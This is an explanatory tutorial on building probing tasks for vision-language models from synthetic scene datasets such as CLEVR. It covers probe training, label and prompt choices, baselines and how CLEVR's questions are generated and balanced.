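# Designing probing tasks from synthetic visual reasoning datasets

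## Probes, activations and synthetic visual questions

Probing tests what information a neural network holds in its internal states. A researcher passes inputs through a trained network, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each input from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts the property well for inputs it wasn't trained on, the numbers carry information about that property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) similarly define probes as supervised models that predict a property from a restricted view of a network's internal representation.

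Researchers now apply probing to vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and usually produce text. Suppose a computer-drawn scene contains a small green metal cylinder and a large brown metal cube. The model receives the picture and the question "What colour is the small cylinder?" A conventional test would compare the model's answer with the correct one, green. A probing test checks whether a classifier can recover "green" from the numbers inside the model. The two results can differ because a model may encode a property without using it to answer.

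### From an image to activations

Most open VLMs chain together three components. A vision encoder extracts features from the image, a projector translates them into a language model's input format, and the language model processes image and text together (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*).

That input format is a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the language model represents each one by a vector, an ordered list of numbers. For an image, the vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares, or patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on VLMs, describes the usual method. The encoder flattens each patch (16 × 16 pixels, say) into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a trained matrix to get a vector of fixed length.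 The patch vectors then go through a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each vector with information from the others. A patch that shows only a strip of green metal can therefore end up with a vector that also reflects the cylinder around it. In LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, the encoder turns a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patch tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a paper on discarding superfluous image tokens.

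The projector can be very simple. The first LLaVA model, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), multiplies every patch vector by a single trained matrix to produce a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model can then process an image patch much as it processes a word. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a more complex design. Its projector merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, and features from three intermediate depths of the vision encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model. Any attempt to locate where a colour first becomes readable in Qwen3-VL has to account for these extra inputs.

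The language model receives one sequence, typically the image tokens followed by the question tokens, and processes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token position and computes a new vector of the same length for each, using the vectors at other positions as well. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, which is the first token of the answer.

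An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position for one input. It is usually written *h*, and the number of values it contains is written *d*. For an image of 576 tokens and a question of 14 tokens, each layer of the language model computes 590 activations. The vision encoder has its own layers and activations.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most current VLMs the image tokens come before the question and each position can draw only on positions before it. The activations at the image tokens are therefore the same whatever the question is. If one question asks for the colour of the small cylinder in the example scene and another asks for the colour of the large cube, the correct labels are green and brown. A probe that receives only the image-token activations must give the same prediction for both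 questions, so at least one prediction will be wrong. A researcher can avoid this problem by giving the probe the object's location, as Veikherman and colleagues do when they restrict their measurements to the image tokens inside a box around the object. The researcher can also read activations at or after the question, where the model has been able to combine the question with the image.

### A probe for colour

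To build a colour probe, a researcher collects a few thousand pictures, each with a question about the colour of one object, and runs the VLM on all of them. From each run the researcher keeps one activation, for example the one at the last token position of a middle layer, and pairs it with the true colour. The VLM is frozen: its own parameters stay fixed from start to finish. The only thing that learns is a classifier of the form

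softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

*W* is a table of numbers with one row per colour and *d* columns, and *b* holds one number per colour. Multiplying *W* by *h* and adding *b* gives each colour a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

In a toy example with three colours, each activation has two numbers, the rows of *W* are (1, 0) for green, (0, 1) for brown and (−1, −1) for red, and *b* is zero. The activation (2, 1) receives scores of 2, 1 and −3, which softmax converts into probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, so the probe predicts green. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to give the correct colours higher probabilities across the training items. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability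 given to the correct label. If green is correct, the cross-entropy here is about 0.32, and it would be zero if the probe gave green a probability of one.

Real activations are much longer. If *d* is 4,096, a probe for eight colours has 32,776 adjustable numbers, more than enough to fit accidental patterns in a few thousand training items. Its accuracy should therefore be measured on items it was not trained on. With eight equally common colours, random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. A probe that reaches 80% on unseen items is using information in the activations that correlates with colour, though that information may not be colour itself.

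A score near 12.5% is harder to interpret, because the information may be present at another layer or position, or in a form that no linear rule can extract. Theodoridis and colleagues state that they use "not encoded" to mean not *linearly* encoded.

### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced this kind of classifier to study the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system, since a probe measures the network without changing it. They fitted a separate probe at each of 17 points in ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet categories. The probe on the raw input got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every point in between.

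Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so a later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one. (In information theory this is the data processing inequality: if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *Z* carries no more information about *X* than *Y* does.) Alain and Bengio argue that the probes still improve with depth because a probe measures how easily a linear rule can extract the information, rather than how much information there is. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The printout contains everything the photograph does, but a person could not recognize the lion from it quickly enough to escape.

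In their simplest experiment, on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes did well even before the network was trained. Its random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that training gave the network the information in question. Part of the score may come from the input and from the probe's own learning.

Alain and Bengio mostly predicted the categories their networks had been trained to recognise, though they noted that one could use any other set of labels instead. In the same year, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, worked out how to choose such labels for language. They studied sentence vectors, each of which represents a whole sentence. They proposed generating sentences whose exact grammatical structure was known, then training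 simple classifiers to recover one feature at a time from the vectors.

Ettinger and colleagues compared three kinds of sentence vector. Two were plain averages of word vectors, which lose word order; the third, Skip-Thought, preserves it. Each task used 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences. In the first, a classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained the word "school", and it scored 100% with all three kinds of vector. In the second, every sentence contained "school", and the classifier had to decide whether the school was performing the action or undergoing it. It scored about 48% with the averages, no better than chance, and 91% with Skip-Thought.

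The second task is informative because "school" occurs in both classes of sentence. If the task had contrasted sentences in which a school acts with sentences that don't mention a school, the averaged vectors would presumably have scored close to 100% again, and a careless reader would have concluded that they represent who did what to whom. Most of the work in a probing study is choosing items that rule out shortcuts like detecting a single word.

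### Why rendered scenes are better material than photographs

Ettinger and colleagues could generate the sentences they needed, but researchers who use photographs do not have that freedom. The properties of real objects are correlated. Bananas, for example, are mostly yellow, and fire engines are mostly red and always large. A probe that appears to recover colour from photographs may be recovering the kind of object and inferring the colour from that.

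Questions about photographs bring further regularities. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "What covers the ground?", which people tend to ask when the picture shows snow, so a system can learn to reply "snow" without examining the picture. The paper also criticizes photographic question sets for mixing several sources of failure, since a wrong answer could come from poor recognition, poor reasoning or a gap in everyday knowledge.

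The other difficulty is that someone has to label the objects in each photograph and their materials, and anything the annotators leave out cannot be used for probing. Photographs can still be useful. Veikherman and colleagues probed for colour, material and shape on more than 6,000 of them, but they relied on an existing collection whose annotations recorded where objects were and which attribute values were present or absent.

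To make a synthetic image, a program first generates a scene graph, a machine-readable list of the objects with their attributes and spatial relations, and then renders the image from it. Every attribute of every object is therefore labeled before the image exists. The researcher can also control how often each combination of attributes occurs, or change one entry in the list and render the scene again, for example to make a cylinder red while leaving everything else unchanged.

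Theodoridis and colleagues used this last possibility in a driving simulator. They rendered street scenes that differed in only one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian was walking, and made 500 images for each alternative at each of several distances. With photographs, a probe might instead pick up other differences between streets with and without pedestrians. Probes on averaged patch activations detected the pedestrian's presence almost perfectly from the middle-to-late layers of the vision encoder onwards, but the walking direction was not explicitly encoded in the same way.

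### The CLEVR world

Johnson and colleagues' CLEVR is the best-known synthetic dataset of visual questions about objects. It contains 100,000 rendered images and about a million questions, which a program generates from the same scene graphs used to render the images. Each image shows three to ten simple objects on a plain surface, and each object has four attributes.

| Attribute | Possible values | Accuracy of blind guessing |
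|---|---|---|
| Shape | cube, sphere, cylinder | 33.3% |
| Size | small, large | 50% |
| Material | shiny metal, matte rubber | 50% |
| Colour | eight colours | 12.5% |

The last column assumes that all values are equally common as answers. The four attributes allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 different kinds of object, and because the program draws each attribute at random, a cylinder is no more likely to be green than a cube is. This avoids the correlations between attributes that cause problems in photographs, at least within single objects. But CLEVR objects don't resemble much outside the dataset. Johnson and colleagues caution that a system built by hand for CLEVR could do well on it and fail on real images, and they recommend using the dataset alongside others.

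The scene with the green cylinder and the brown cube comes from this world and simplifies an example in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used CLEVR to probe eight VLMs. The scene graph records the shape, size, material and colour of each object, here a small green metal cylinder and a large brown metal cube. The scene has only one small cylinder, so the question about its colour has exactly one answer. The cylinder is the target object, the one whose attribute the probe must predict, and "green" is the label.

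Sheta and colleagues' own question is more roundabout, identifying the small cylinder by the material it shares with "the big brown thing" and then asking for the cylinder's colour. Brown, the wrong answer, therefore appears in both the picture and the text, while green, the right answer, appears only in the picture. A probe that only detects which colours are present has little basis for choosing green. To predict "green" reliably, it needs activations that connect that colour to the small cylinder.

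To design a test on such scenes, the researcher first decides what claim the probe should support and what input the model will receive. The researcher then creates the images and questions, with a separate question set for each attribute, looks for other ways to predict the answer, and splits the items into training and test data. The last steps are to choose which activations to read, train the probe and its controls, and work out what the resulting accuracy implies about the model.

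## Deciding what the probe should show and what the model is given

"The model represents colour" can mean several things. In the scene with the small green metal cylinder and the large brown metal cube, it could mean that the activations show only that the picture contains something green, that they show the small cylinder is green, or that the model has worked out the answer "green" to a question about the cylinder. A researcher has to choose among these claims before making any data, because each one needs its own labels and usually its own prompt, the text given to the model with the image.

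### Three claims about a green cylinder

| Claim | Prompt | Label for the example scene | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene claim: some object is green | "Describe the image." | green yes, brown yes, six other colours no | The activations carry information about which colours occur in the scene |
| Object claim: the small cylinder is green | "Is there a small cylinder in the image?" | green | The activations carry information about the colour of the object that the prompt describes |
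| Answer claim: the model has worked out "green" | "What colour is the small cylinder?" | green | The activations carry the answer to the question in the prompt |

The scene claim needs eight yes/no labels, one per colour, because green and brown are both present. A softmax probe is unsuitable because raising one colour's probability lowers the others'. The usual alternative converts each colour's score into a probability separately. Swapping the colours of the cylinder and the cube would leave all eight labels unchanged, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show whether the model connects green with the cylinder.

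For the object claim, the label depends on the target object: "green" for the cylinder and "brown" for the cube. The probe therefore needs activations that single out the target. The researcher can take them from the object's location or use a prompt that describes the object without giving its colour. Veikherman and colleagues divide the visual evidence for a question such as "What is the color of the car?" into two parts, each with its own probe. One tests whether the representation locates the car, and the other tests whether the representation of the car supports the correct colour more strongly than other colours. They count the evidence as present only if both tests succeed. An ordinary colour probe doesn't test the two parts separately, so when it fails on the cylinder, the model may have lost the colour or may never have located the cylinder.

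For the answer claim, the label also depends on the question. "What material is the small cylinder?" has the label "metal", although the image and the target are unchanged. If a probe recovers "green" after the colour question, that result so far supports only the object claim, because the probe might recover the colour equally well after the material question. The researcher can check this by testing for colour on the same scenes under both questions.

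The choice of label can reverse the apparent result. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) studied questions about which of two objects, listed as options A and B, is closer to the camera. They trained two probes on the same activations from the last position of the prompt, one to predict the closer object and the other to predict the letter of the correct option. If the closer object is a mug listed as option A, swapping the options changes the letter label to B but leaves the object label as "mug".

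On rendered scenes, the object probe generally stayed near chance, while the letter probe peaked at 91.3% in a Qwen3-VL model and 85.3% in a LLaVA-OneVision model. A researcher using only the object probe might have concluded that the depth order was missing at the end of the prompt, even though the activations there held it as an option letter. Probes could also read the depth order directly from the difference between the two objects' image tokens, scoring above 97.3% in every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B's language model.

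The label in that experiment is the correct letter, whether or not the model chose it. A researcher can instead use the model's own reply as the label, and the two labels differ when the model is wrong. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines pictures in which the true count differs from the familiar one, such as a picture of a five-legged dog. At each layer, probes at the last prompt position estimated a probability for each count from 1 to 9. In 49.8% of the cases where the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the familiar but wrong number, and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, the true number had received more than half the probability at an intermediate layer where the probe was reliable. The familiar number overtook it in later layers. On these pictures, probe accuracy should therefore fall towards the last layers if the label is the true count,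 and rise if the label is the model's reply.

### What the prompt changes

*TaskVICL* (2026), a paper on choosing worked examples for VLM prompts, points out that activations at the last prompt position change with the requested prediction even when the image stays the same.

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured how much the prompt changes a model's activations. They gave six models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, the same texts or images under different prompts and compared the activations at the last prompt token. The normalised squared difference was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and grew to between 0.1 and 1 in the last ones. The activations also became organised around the task in the prompt. In a late layer of LLaVA-OneVision, the activations for 1,000 photographs were arranged by the number of people in them when the prompt was "How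 many people?" but not when it was "Are there people?"

A neutral prompt removes this influence from the comparison between items. If every item carries the text "Describe the image.", the text cannot distinguish a green scene from a brown one, so anything the probe recovers about colour must come from the picture. The result then shows what the model keeps about colour when the prompt doesn't single it out. This result is still specific to that prompt, since the model might keep more or less under another neutral instruction.

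The drawback of a neutral prompt is that nothing in the input marks colour as relevant, so the probe has to learn what to look for from the labels alone. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), which tested Qwen3-VL-4B on objects in photographs, found that probes trained with few labelled examples and no prompt indicating the relevant property relied on the most salient information, object identity. Identity is often correlated with colour in photographs, so this reliance can go unnoticed. In CLEVR, shape doesn't predict colour, so a probe that detected only shape would score at chance on colour.

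Including the question makes the relevant information easier to find, but it may also change what the probe detects. After "What colour is the small cylinder?", a probe on the last layers may recover "green" because the model is about to produce that word. This suits the answer claim. For the object claim, a question whose answer isn't a colour works better, such as "Is there a small cylinder in the image?" The correct reply is "yes" whether the cylinder is green or brown, so the probe can't recover the colour from the reply.

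The order of image and text matters too, since the image tokens can reflect a question only if it precedes them. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the text first in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*. They made images of three coloured shapes and trained probes on each object's image tokens to predict whether the question was about that object. For example, if the question is "What shapes are above the green square?", the correct label is "yes" only for the shape above the square. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B began near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. When the researchers replaced the question with an empty text, a description of the objects present or a description of absent objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, as one would expect, since the image alone cannot determine the label.

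Song and colleagues also found that the text altered the colour information itself. They estimated a direction in activation space for each colour by averaging the image tokens of all objects with that colour and subtracting the average over all objects. The instruction "Focus on the color of each object in the image." moved an object's tokens further along the direction for its own colour, and an instruction about shape did the same for shape. A colour prompt can therefore make colour easier to read before the model has settled on an answer. A difference in probe results between the colour question and the material question supports the claim that the model has settled on an answer, but doesn't prove it.

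A colour probe's accuracy is least trustworthy when the prompt names the target's colour. If every question has the form "Is there a green cylinder in the image?" and the object is always present, activations at later positions can encode the word "green", and a probe could reach 100% accuracy with a blank image. Sheta and colleagues average activations over all input tokens, which includes the question words directly. One of their questions asks for the material of a big object that is the same colour as "the small metal cylinder". "Metal" describes a different object here, so copying it may or may not give the right label, and finding out how often it would requires checking the whole question set.

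Probing a part of the network that receives no text is a useful check on whether a probe is relying on words in the prompt. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses questions that name the part of the diagram they ask about, with separate probes for the vision encoder, the language model's image positions and its text positions. In LLaVA-1.5, one of the models tested, the vision encoder processes only the picture, so a probe there cannot copy a word from the prompt.

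### Asked, mentioned and background attributes

If a scene contains a cube and a small cylinder, and the prompt is "What colour is the small cylinder?", colour is the asked attribute. Size and shape are mentioned attributes, because the prompt uses them to identify the cylinder. The cylinder's material is an unmentioned attribute, and the cube's colour, shape, size and material are background attributes. A probe may score well on a mentioned attribute without any information from the picture, but it needs that information to score well on an unmentioned one, unless other wording gives the value away.

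In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of attribute using 2,400 CLEVR images, 300 for each number of objects from three to ten. They asked "Is there a … in the image? Reply in one word." and filled the gap with one object's shape, plus as few other attributes as would identify it. In the two-object example scene, "cylinder" would be enough. They also asked about absent objects, but the probes for object attributes used only the questions about objects that were present.

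The probes were linear and read the activations from which the model produces the first token of its reply. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B at its best layer, with the score for uninformed guessing in brackets. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the per-label accuracies so that a common label can't inflate the result.

| Attribute | Target object | Background objects |
|---|---|---|
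| Colour | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.87 (0.50) |
| Shape | 1.00 (0.33) | 0.83 (0.50) |
| Material | 0.84 (0.50) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Size | 0.89 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.50) |
| Position in a 3 × 3 grid | 0.37 (0.11) | not applicable |

The target column tests the object claim, since each label is the value for one object. The background column tests the scene claim, since each label records whether at least one other object has a given value. The 0.87 for background colour is not a better result than the 0.85 for target colour, because guessing is right half the time for background colour and an eighth of the time for target colour.

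We can learn very little about vision from the perfect score for target shape, because the prompt always names the shape and the named object is always present. A classifier given only the prompt would also score 1.00. The baseline of 0.33 is the wrong comparison because it assumes guessing without the image or the prompt.

Target colour, material and size are harder to judge, because the prompt mentions them only some of the time. Of the 15,600 descriptions, 11.3% give the shape alone, 72.8% add one adjective, 9.4% add two and 6.5% add three, an average of 1.11 adjectives per description. By a rough calculation, a classifier that copied colour words and otherwise guessed would need a colour word in about 83% of the prompts to reach 0.85. The corresponding figures are 68% for material and 78% for size. Reaching all three scores this way would take about 2.29 adjectives per description, roughly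 twice as many as the prompts contain. At least one of the scores must therefore depend partly on information from the picture, though we can't tell from these totals how much each one does.

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested this directly by comparing attributes that the prompt mentions with those it doesn't. They report this comparison for the model's logits, the scores it assigns to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities, and not for the hidden activations in the table. Probes given only the logits for variants of "yes" and "no" predicted colour, material and size better than chance, whether or not the prompt mentioned them. With somewhat more logits, half as many as the model has layers, accuracy was high for both groups. Mentioned attributes scored higher overall, but the result for unmentioned attributes is stronger evidence about vision because the prompt doesn't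 state their values.

The background results are weaker than the paper's wording suggests. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe accuracy as "near-ceiling" for every scene attribute except the target's grid position. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy, background colour scores 0.74 and shape 0.66, but material scores only 0.34 and size 0.30. An earlier version, from April 2026, used small neural networks as probes and reported 0.69 for background colour, 0.81 for shape, 0.58 for material and 0.74 for size. The figures changed enough between versions that none of them should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

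Material and size also make awkward background labels. CLEVR draws each object's material at random, so nine background objects will all be rubber in only about one scene in 512. Over all the questions about present objects, the background should contain no metal about 4% of the time, mostly in scenes with few objects. A rule that predicted "no metal" whenever a scene had five objects or fewer would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.79 without detecting material at all. But a probe trained on so few negative examples may hardly ever predict "no metal", which would keep its balanced accuracy close to 0.50 even if the information is there. The scores of 0.67 and 0.65 are too low to call "near-ceiling", but they don't show that the model discards material and size. A better background label would be the material of one specified object, with both values equally common.

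Fedzechkina and colleagues repeated the study on photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labeled kinds of object. Probes detected whether a person was present with a score of 0.94 and found the target's grid position with a score of 0.50. The prompts may have contributed to both results, because people appear with bicycles more often than by chance, and some kinds of object may tend to occupy certain parts of a photograph. The researchers note that objects and their surroundings do not co-occur at random. In CLEVR, the word "cylinder" does not help predict the other objects.

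### Writing down the claim

A researcher can settle most of these matters on one page before rendering any images. The example continues with the object claim about colour.

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the model, the property, the object and the place in the network. For example: "In Qwen3-VL-8B, the middle-layer activations at the last prompt position carry the colour of the object that the prompt describes."
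2. Write the label for the example scene, then change one thing at a time. The label should change from green to brown when the target becomes the cube, and it should stay green when the prompt asks about the cylinder's material.
3. Write out the full prompt, including any answer options and the order of image and text. Mark each attribute as asked, mentioned, unmentioned or background. "Is there a small cylinder in the image?" passes, because colour is unmentioned and the reply is not a colour.
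4. Work out the score of a classifier that reads only the prompt, and use it as the baseline if it is above chance. If the wording gives no clue to the colour, it stays at 12.5%.
5. Decide which result would count against the claim, and list the other explanations for such a result. For a score near 12.5%, the list should include the possibility that the model never located the cylinder.
6. Write down the nearest stronger claim that the test cannot support. Here it would be "the model uses the cylinder's colour when it answers questions", which would require changing the activations and observing the replies.

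## How the images and questions are generated

After settling the claim and the prompt, the researcher needs scenes and questions that fit them. CLEVR's generator calculates the answers from the scene graph, not the picture, so the recorded answer can be "green" even if the green object is barely visible.

### Sampling and rendering a scene

The generator draws each object's attributes and position at random, but limits where objects can go. Johnson and colleagues do not allow objects to intersect and require each one to be at least partly visible. They also keep a small horizontal and vertical margin between the centres of any two objects in the picture. CLEVR's questions have no term for "level with", so without the margins a difference too small to see could decide whether one object is left of another.

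The generator then randomly shifts the camera and lights slightly, and Blender, a 3D graphics program, renders the image. Two small green metal cylinders will rarely produce the same pixels, so it is harder for a probe to succeed by matching one exact shade.

A designer can change many of these settings. One command, posted as a comment on nanlliu's *clevr_data_generation.ipynb* (2021), generates 128 × 128 pixel images with one to five objects, each with at least 100 visible pixels. That minimum is about 0.6% of the picture, or roughly 3.5 of the 576 patches in LLaVA-1.5. A probe may fail on objects this small because of the picture rather than the model, so a higher minimum makes sense for a colour test.

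### How the generator defines "behind" and "left"

People use words like "behind" in ways that depend on viewpoint and context. Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to generate questions that matched this usage, so they adopted a geometric rule. They project the camera's viewing direction onto the ground to get the "behind" direction. One object is behind another if its position on the ground is further along that direction. The other three relations work similarly.

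Suppose the camera points along (3, 4, −5), where the third number is height. Dropping the height leaves (3, 4), and scaling this to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). An object at ground position (*x*, *y*) has a "behind" value of 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*. The "left" direction is at right angles to this, (−0.8, 0.6), so the object's "left" value is −0.8*x* + 0.6*y*. The table gives both values for the green cylinder and brown cube from the earlier example and for two more objects.

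| Object | Ground position | "Behind" value | "Left" value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small green metal cylinder | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| 2. Large brown metal cube | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Small red rubber sphere | (−2, −1) | −2 | 1 |
| 4. Large blue rubber cylinder | (1, −2) | −1 | −2 |

The green cylinder is behind the cube because 1 is greater than 0, and to its left because 2 is greater than 0.

The rule is unambiguous, but it can conflict with where objects appear in the image. In a perspective image, an object's horizontal distance from the centre is proportional to its sideways distance from the camera's line of sight divided by its depth. Suppose one object is 2 units to the left at depth 10 and another is 1.5 units to the left at depth 5. The first is further left on the ground, but the second appears further left in the image because 1.5/5 is greater than 2/10. This hardly matters for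 a colour probe, but a researcher probing for "left of" should check that the ground and image positions give the same label.

### From a program to a question

Every CLEVR question has a functional program, a sequence of elementary operations that computes the answer from the scene graph. "Filter" keeps the objects with a given attribute value. "Unique" returns the object from a set that contains exactly one, and "relate" returns all objects that stand in a given relation to a given object. "Query" returns one of an object's attributes. Other operations count the objects in a set, test whether any exist, combine two sets, find objects that share an attribute value, or compare two numbers or attribute values. The last operation determines the question type.

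Take the question "What colour is the cylinder to the left of the cube?" In the four-object scene its program runs as follows.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scene | objects 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Filter shape: cube | object 2 |
| 3 | Unique | object 2, as a single object |
| 4 | Relate: left | objects 1 and 3 |
| 5 | Filter shape: cylinder | object 1 |
| 6 | Unique | object 1, as a single object |
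| 7 | Query colour | green |

The question type is query-colour and the target is object 1, the small green cylinder.

Johnson and colleagues generated such programs from 90 question families, each with one program template and an average of four text templates. One family has the text template "How many <C> <M> things are there?", where <C> stands for a colour and <M> for a material. Setting the colour to red and leaving the material blank produces "How many red things are there?" The generator fills in the program template with the same values and removes the material filter because its slot is blank.

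The researchers wrote one or two text templates for each family and paid crowd workers to rephrase them. The generator also varies individual words, so a cube may be called a "block" and a metal object "shiny". Varied wording makes a probing result less dependent on one phrase. However, a check for attribute words in the prompt has to include synonyms, since "shiny" reveals the material just as "metal" does.

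### Ill-posed and degenerate questions

Filling the slots at random produces many bad questions. A question is ill-posed, and has no correct label, if one of its descriptions matches no object or several when the program needs exactly one. "What colour is the cylinder?" is ill-posed in the example scene because the filter returns objects 1 and 4, so "unique" fails.

A degenerate question has a correct answer but refers unnecessarily to another object. For example, "What colour is the sphere to the left of the cube?" is degenerate if the scene has only one sphere. The label is still correct, so the unnecessary reference may not affect a simple colour probe. But the question can't test whether the model can locate a target through its relation to another object.

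Removing degenerate questions doesn't remove every shortcut. If the large blue cylinder were green as well, "What colour is the cylinder to the left of the cube?" would still need "to the left of the cube" to identify one cylinder, but either cylinder would give the right answer. Johnson and colleagues therefore computed the shortest version of each program that still gave the original answer, allowing intermediate steps to return several objects. On questions asking for an attribute, the error rates of the systems they tested rose with the length of this shortened program and appeared unrelated to the length of the original program.

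### Searching for valid questions

Trying every combination of slot values would take too long. An object description has slots for size, colour, material and shape, and any of them can be blank, so there are 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 possible descriptions. The largest CLEVR templates have 19 slots, enough for four descriptions and three relations, so there would be 324⁴ × 4³, or about 700 billion, combinations for a single image.

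Johnson and colleagues use a depth-first search instead. The generator fills in the program one step at a time, runs the partial program on the scene graph, and abandons any branch that cannot lead to a valid question. A question-generation script on Johnson's GitHub account (jcjohnson) shows how this works, though it appears to be a development version and the released code may differ.

Each object fits 16 descriptions, one for every choice of which attributes to mention, so at most 64 of the 324 descriptions match anything in the example scene. To describe the reference object, the script keeps only descriptions that match exactly one object, such as "cube" or "small cylinder". If it chooses "cube", it next looks for a relation and a description that together pick out one target, such as "left" and "cylinder". If a branch fails, the search backs up and tries another value. A family can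 also require a slot to stay blank, which prevents questions like "What colour is the green cylinder?"

The script can let some degenerate questions through. When a template combines a relation and a description in one step, the script allows the relation to be unnecessary in up to about a tenth of the options. It runs a final check for degeneracy only on templates with a separate relation step. A researcher who needs every relation to matter should therefore test the finished items by deleting each relation and checking whether the description still picks out one object.

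### Evening out the answers

Even when all the questions in a family are valid, some answers can be much more common than others. If most of the answers were "green", a classifier could do well by recognising the family's wording and always predicting green. Johnson and colleagues reduce this problem with rejection sampling, in which the generator discards some valid questions whose answers are already too common in that family.

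The shared script rejects a new question if the current count for its answer is more than 1.1 times the second-highest count in the family. For example, if a colour family has 23 questions with the answer "green" and 20 with the next most common answer, the limit is 22, so the script rejects another "green" question and continues searching. It also rejects an answer whose count exceeds five times the median count, with the median treated as at least five. The script resets its counts every 250 images, and for each new image it tries the least-used templates first.

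These rules make the answers roughly uniform within each family, although some biases remain. The answers may not be uniform within a subset of the questions, so a researcher who keeps only short questions, or only questions about small objects, needs to count and balance the answers again.

The dataset has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, or about ten per image. Of the questions, 853,554 are unique. Repeated questions can help with probing, because when the same question has different answers on different images, the text alone can't determine the label.

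### What other generators let a designer control

CLEVR leaves most of the scene to chance. Other generators offer simpler images or tighter control, and their text inputs differ too.

*Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced SHAPES, an older and more limited dataset, to test questions that combine several concepts, such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?" SHAPES has 244 distinct questions, all with yes/no answers, and the more common answer is correct 63% of the time. *Learning to Reason* (2017) describes the images as coloured shapes on a 3 × 3 grid and reports 15,616 image-question pairs, an average of 64 per question. The answers can't serve as labels for a colour probe because "yes" and "no" don't name a colour.

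*ShapeWorld* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017) treats a dataset as a set of rules for generating data. The designer specifies the amount of visual noise and the allowed shapes, colours, sizes, locations and rotations, and the program samples two-dimensional scenes within those limits. It can also exclude particular combinations from training. The published experiments used eight shapes and seven colours, and six of the 56 shape-colour combinations appeared only in the validation or test data.

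ShapeWorld pairs each image with a true or false caption, such as "There is a blue circle." The program makes false pairs by altering the caption or drawing a different scene, then checks that the caption isn't accidentally true of the image. False captions are useful when a prompt has to mention colours, because a probe that merely copies the colour word will fail when the caption names the wrong colour. Kuhnle and Copestake note that the program cannot always sample captions perfectly evenly, because it creates the scene before choosing a caption that fits it.

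*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) generates every combination of the chosen properties instead of sampling at random. Its program places flat objects on a 9 × 9 grid, and the same specification always produces the same scenes. The single-object set combines four shapes, six colours and three kinds of sheen (none, matte or glossy) with all 81 cells, which makes 5,832 scenes. The object appears in each cell in exactly 72 scenes, so differences in accuracy between cells can't come from some cells having more blue objects or more stars.

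The accuracy of the tested VLMs depended heavily on the object's position. Each question lists its possible answers in shuffled order, with every order equally common.

Rizzoli and colleagues criticise SHAPES and CLEVR for not guaranteeing a uniform distribution of scenes. Drawing 5,832 scenes at random, with replacement, from CIVET's 5,832 possibilities would miss about 37% of them, but each colour would still appear about 972 times, with a standard deviation of about 28. Random sampling is therefore adequate for testing a claim about colour in general, but testing a claim about colour at each position requires the full grid of scenes.

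They also point out that CLEVR's shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects can confound an evaluation, and that VLMs may have been trained on CLEVR. New scenes would avoid reusing the exact images, but a model trained on the originals would still have learned the style.

| Generator | Images | What the designer can control | Main drawback for a colour probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES | Flat shapes on a 3 × 3 grid | Choice among 244 existing questions | Yes/no answers cannot serve as colour labels |
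| ShapeWorld | Flat shapes at sampled positions | Attribute ranges, number of objects, noise, excluded combinations | Captions often name a colour |
| CLEVR | Three to ten rendered 3D objects | Number and spacing of objects, question families | Objects may be partly hidden, and random sampling leaves some combinations rare |
| CIVET | Flat shapes on a 9 × 9 grid | Every combination of attributes and position, question wording, order of options | The scenes are very simple |

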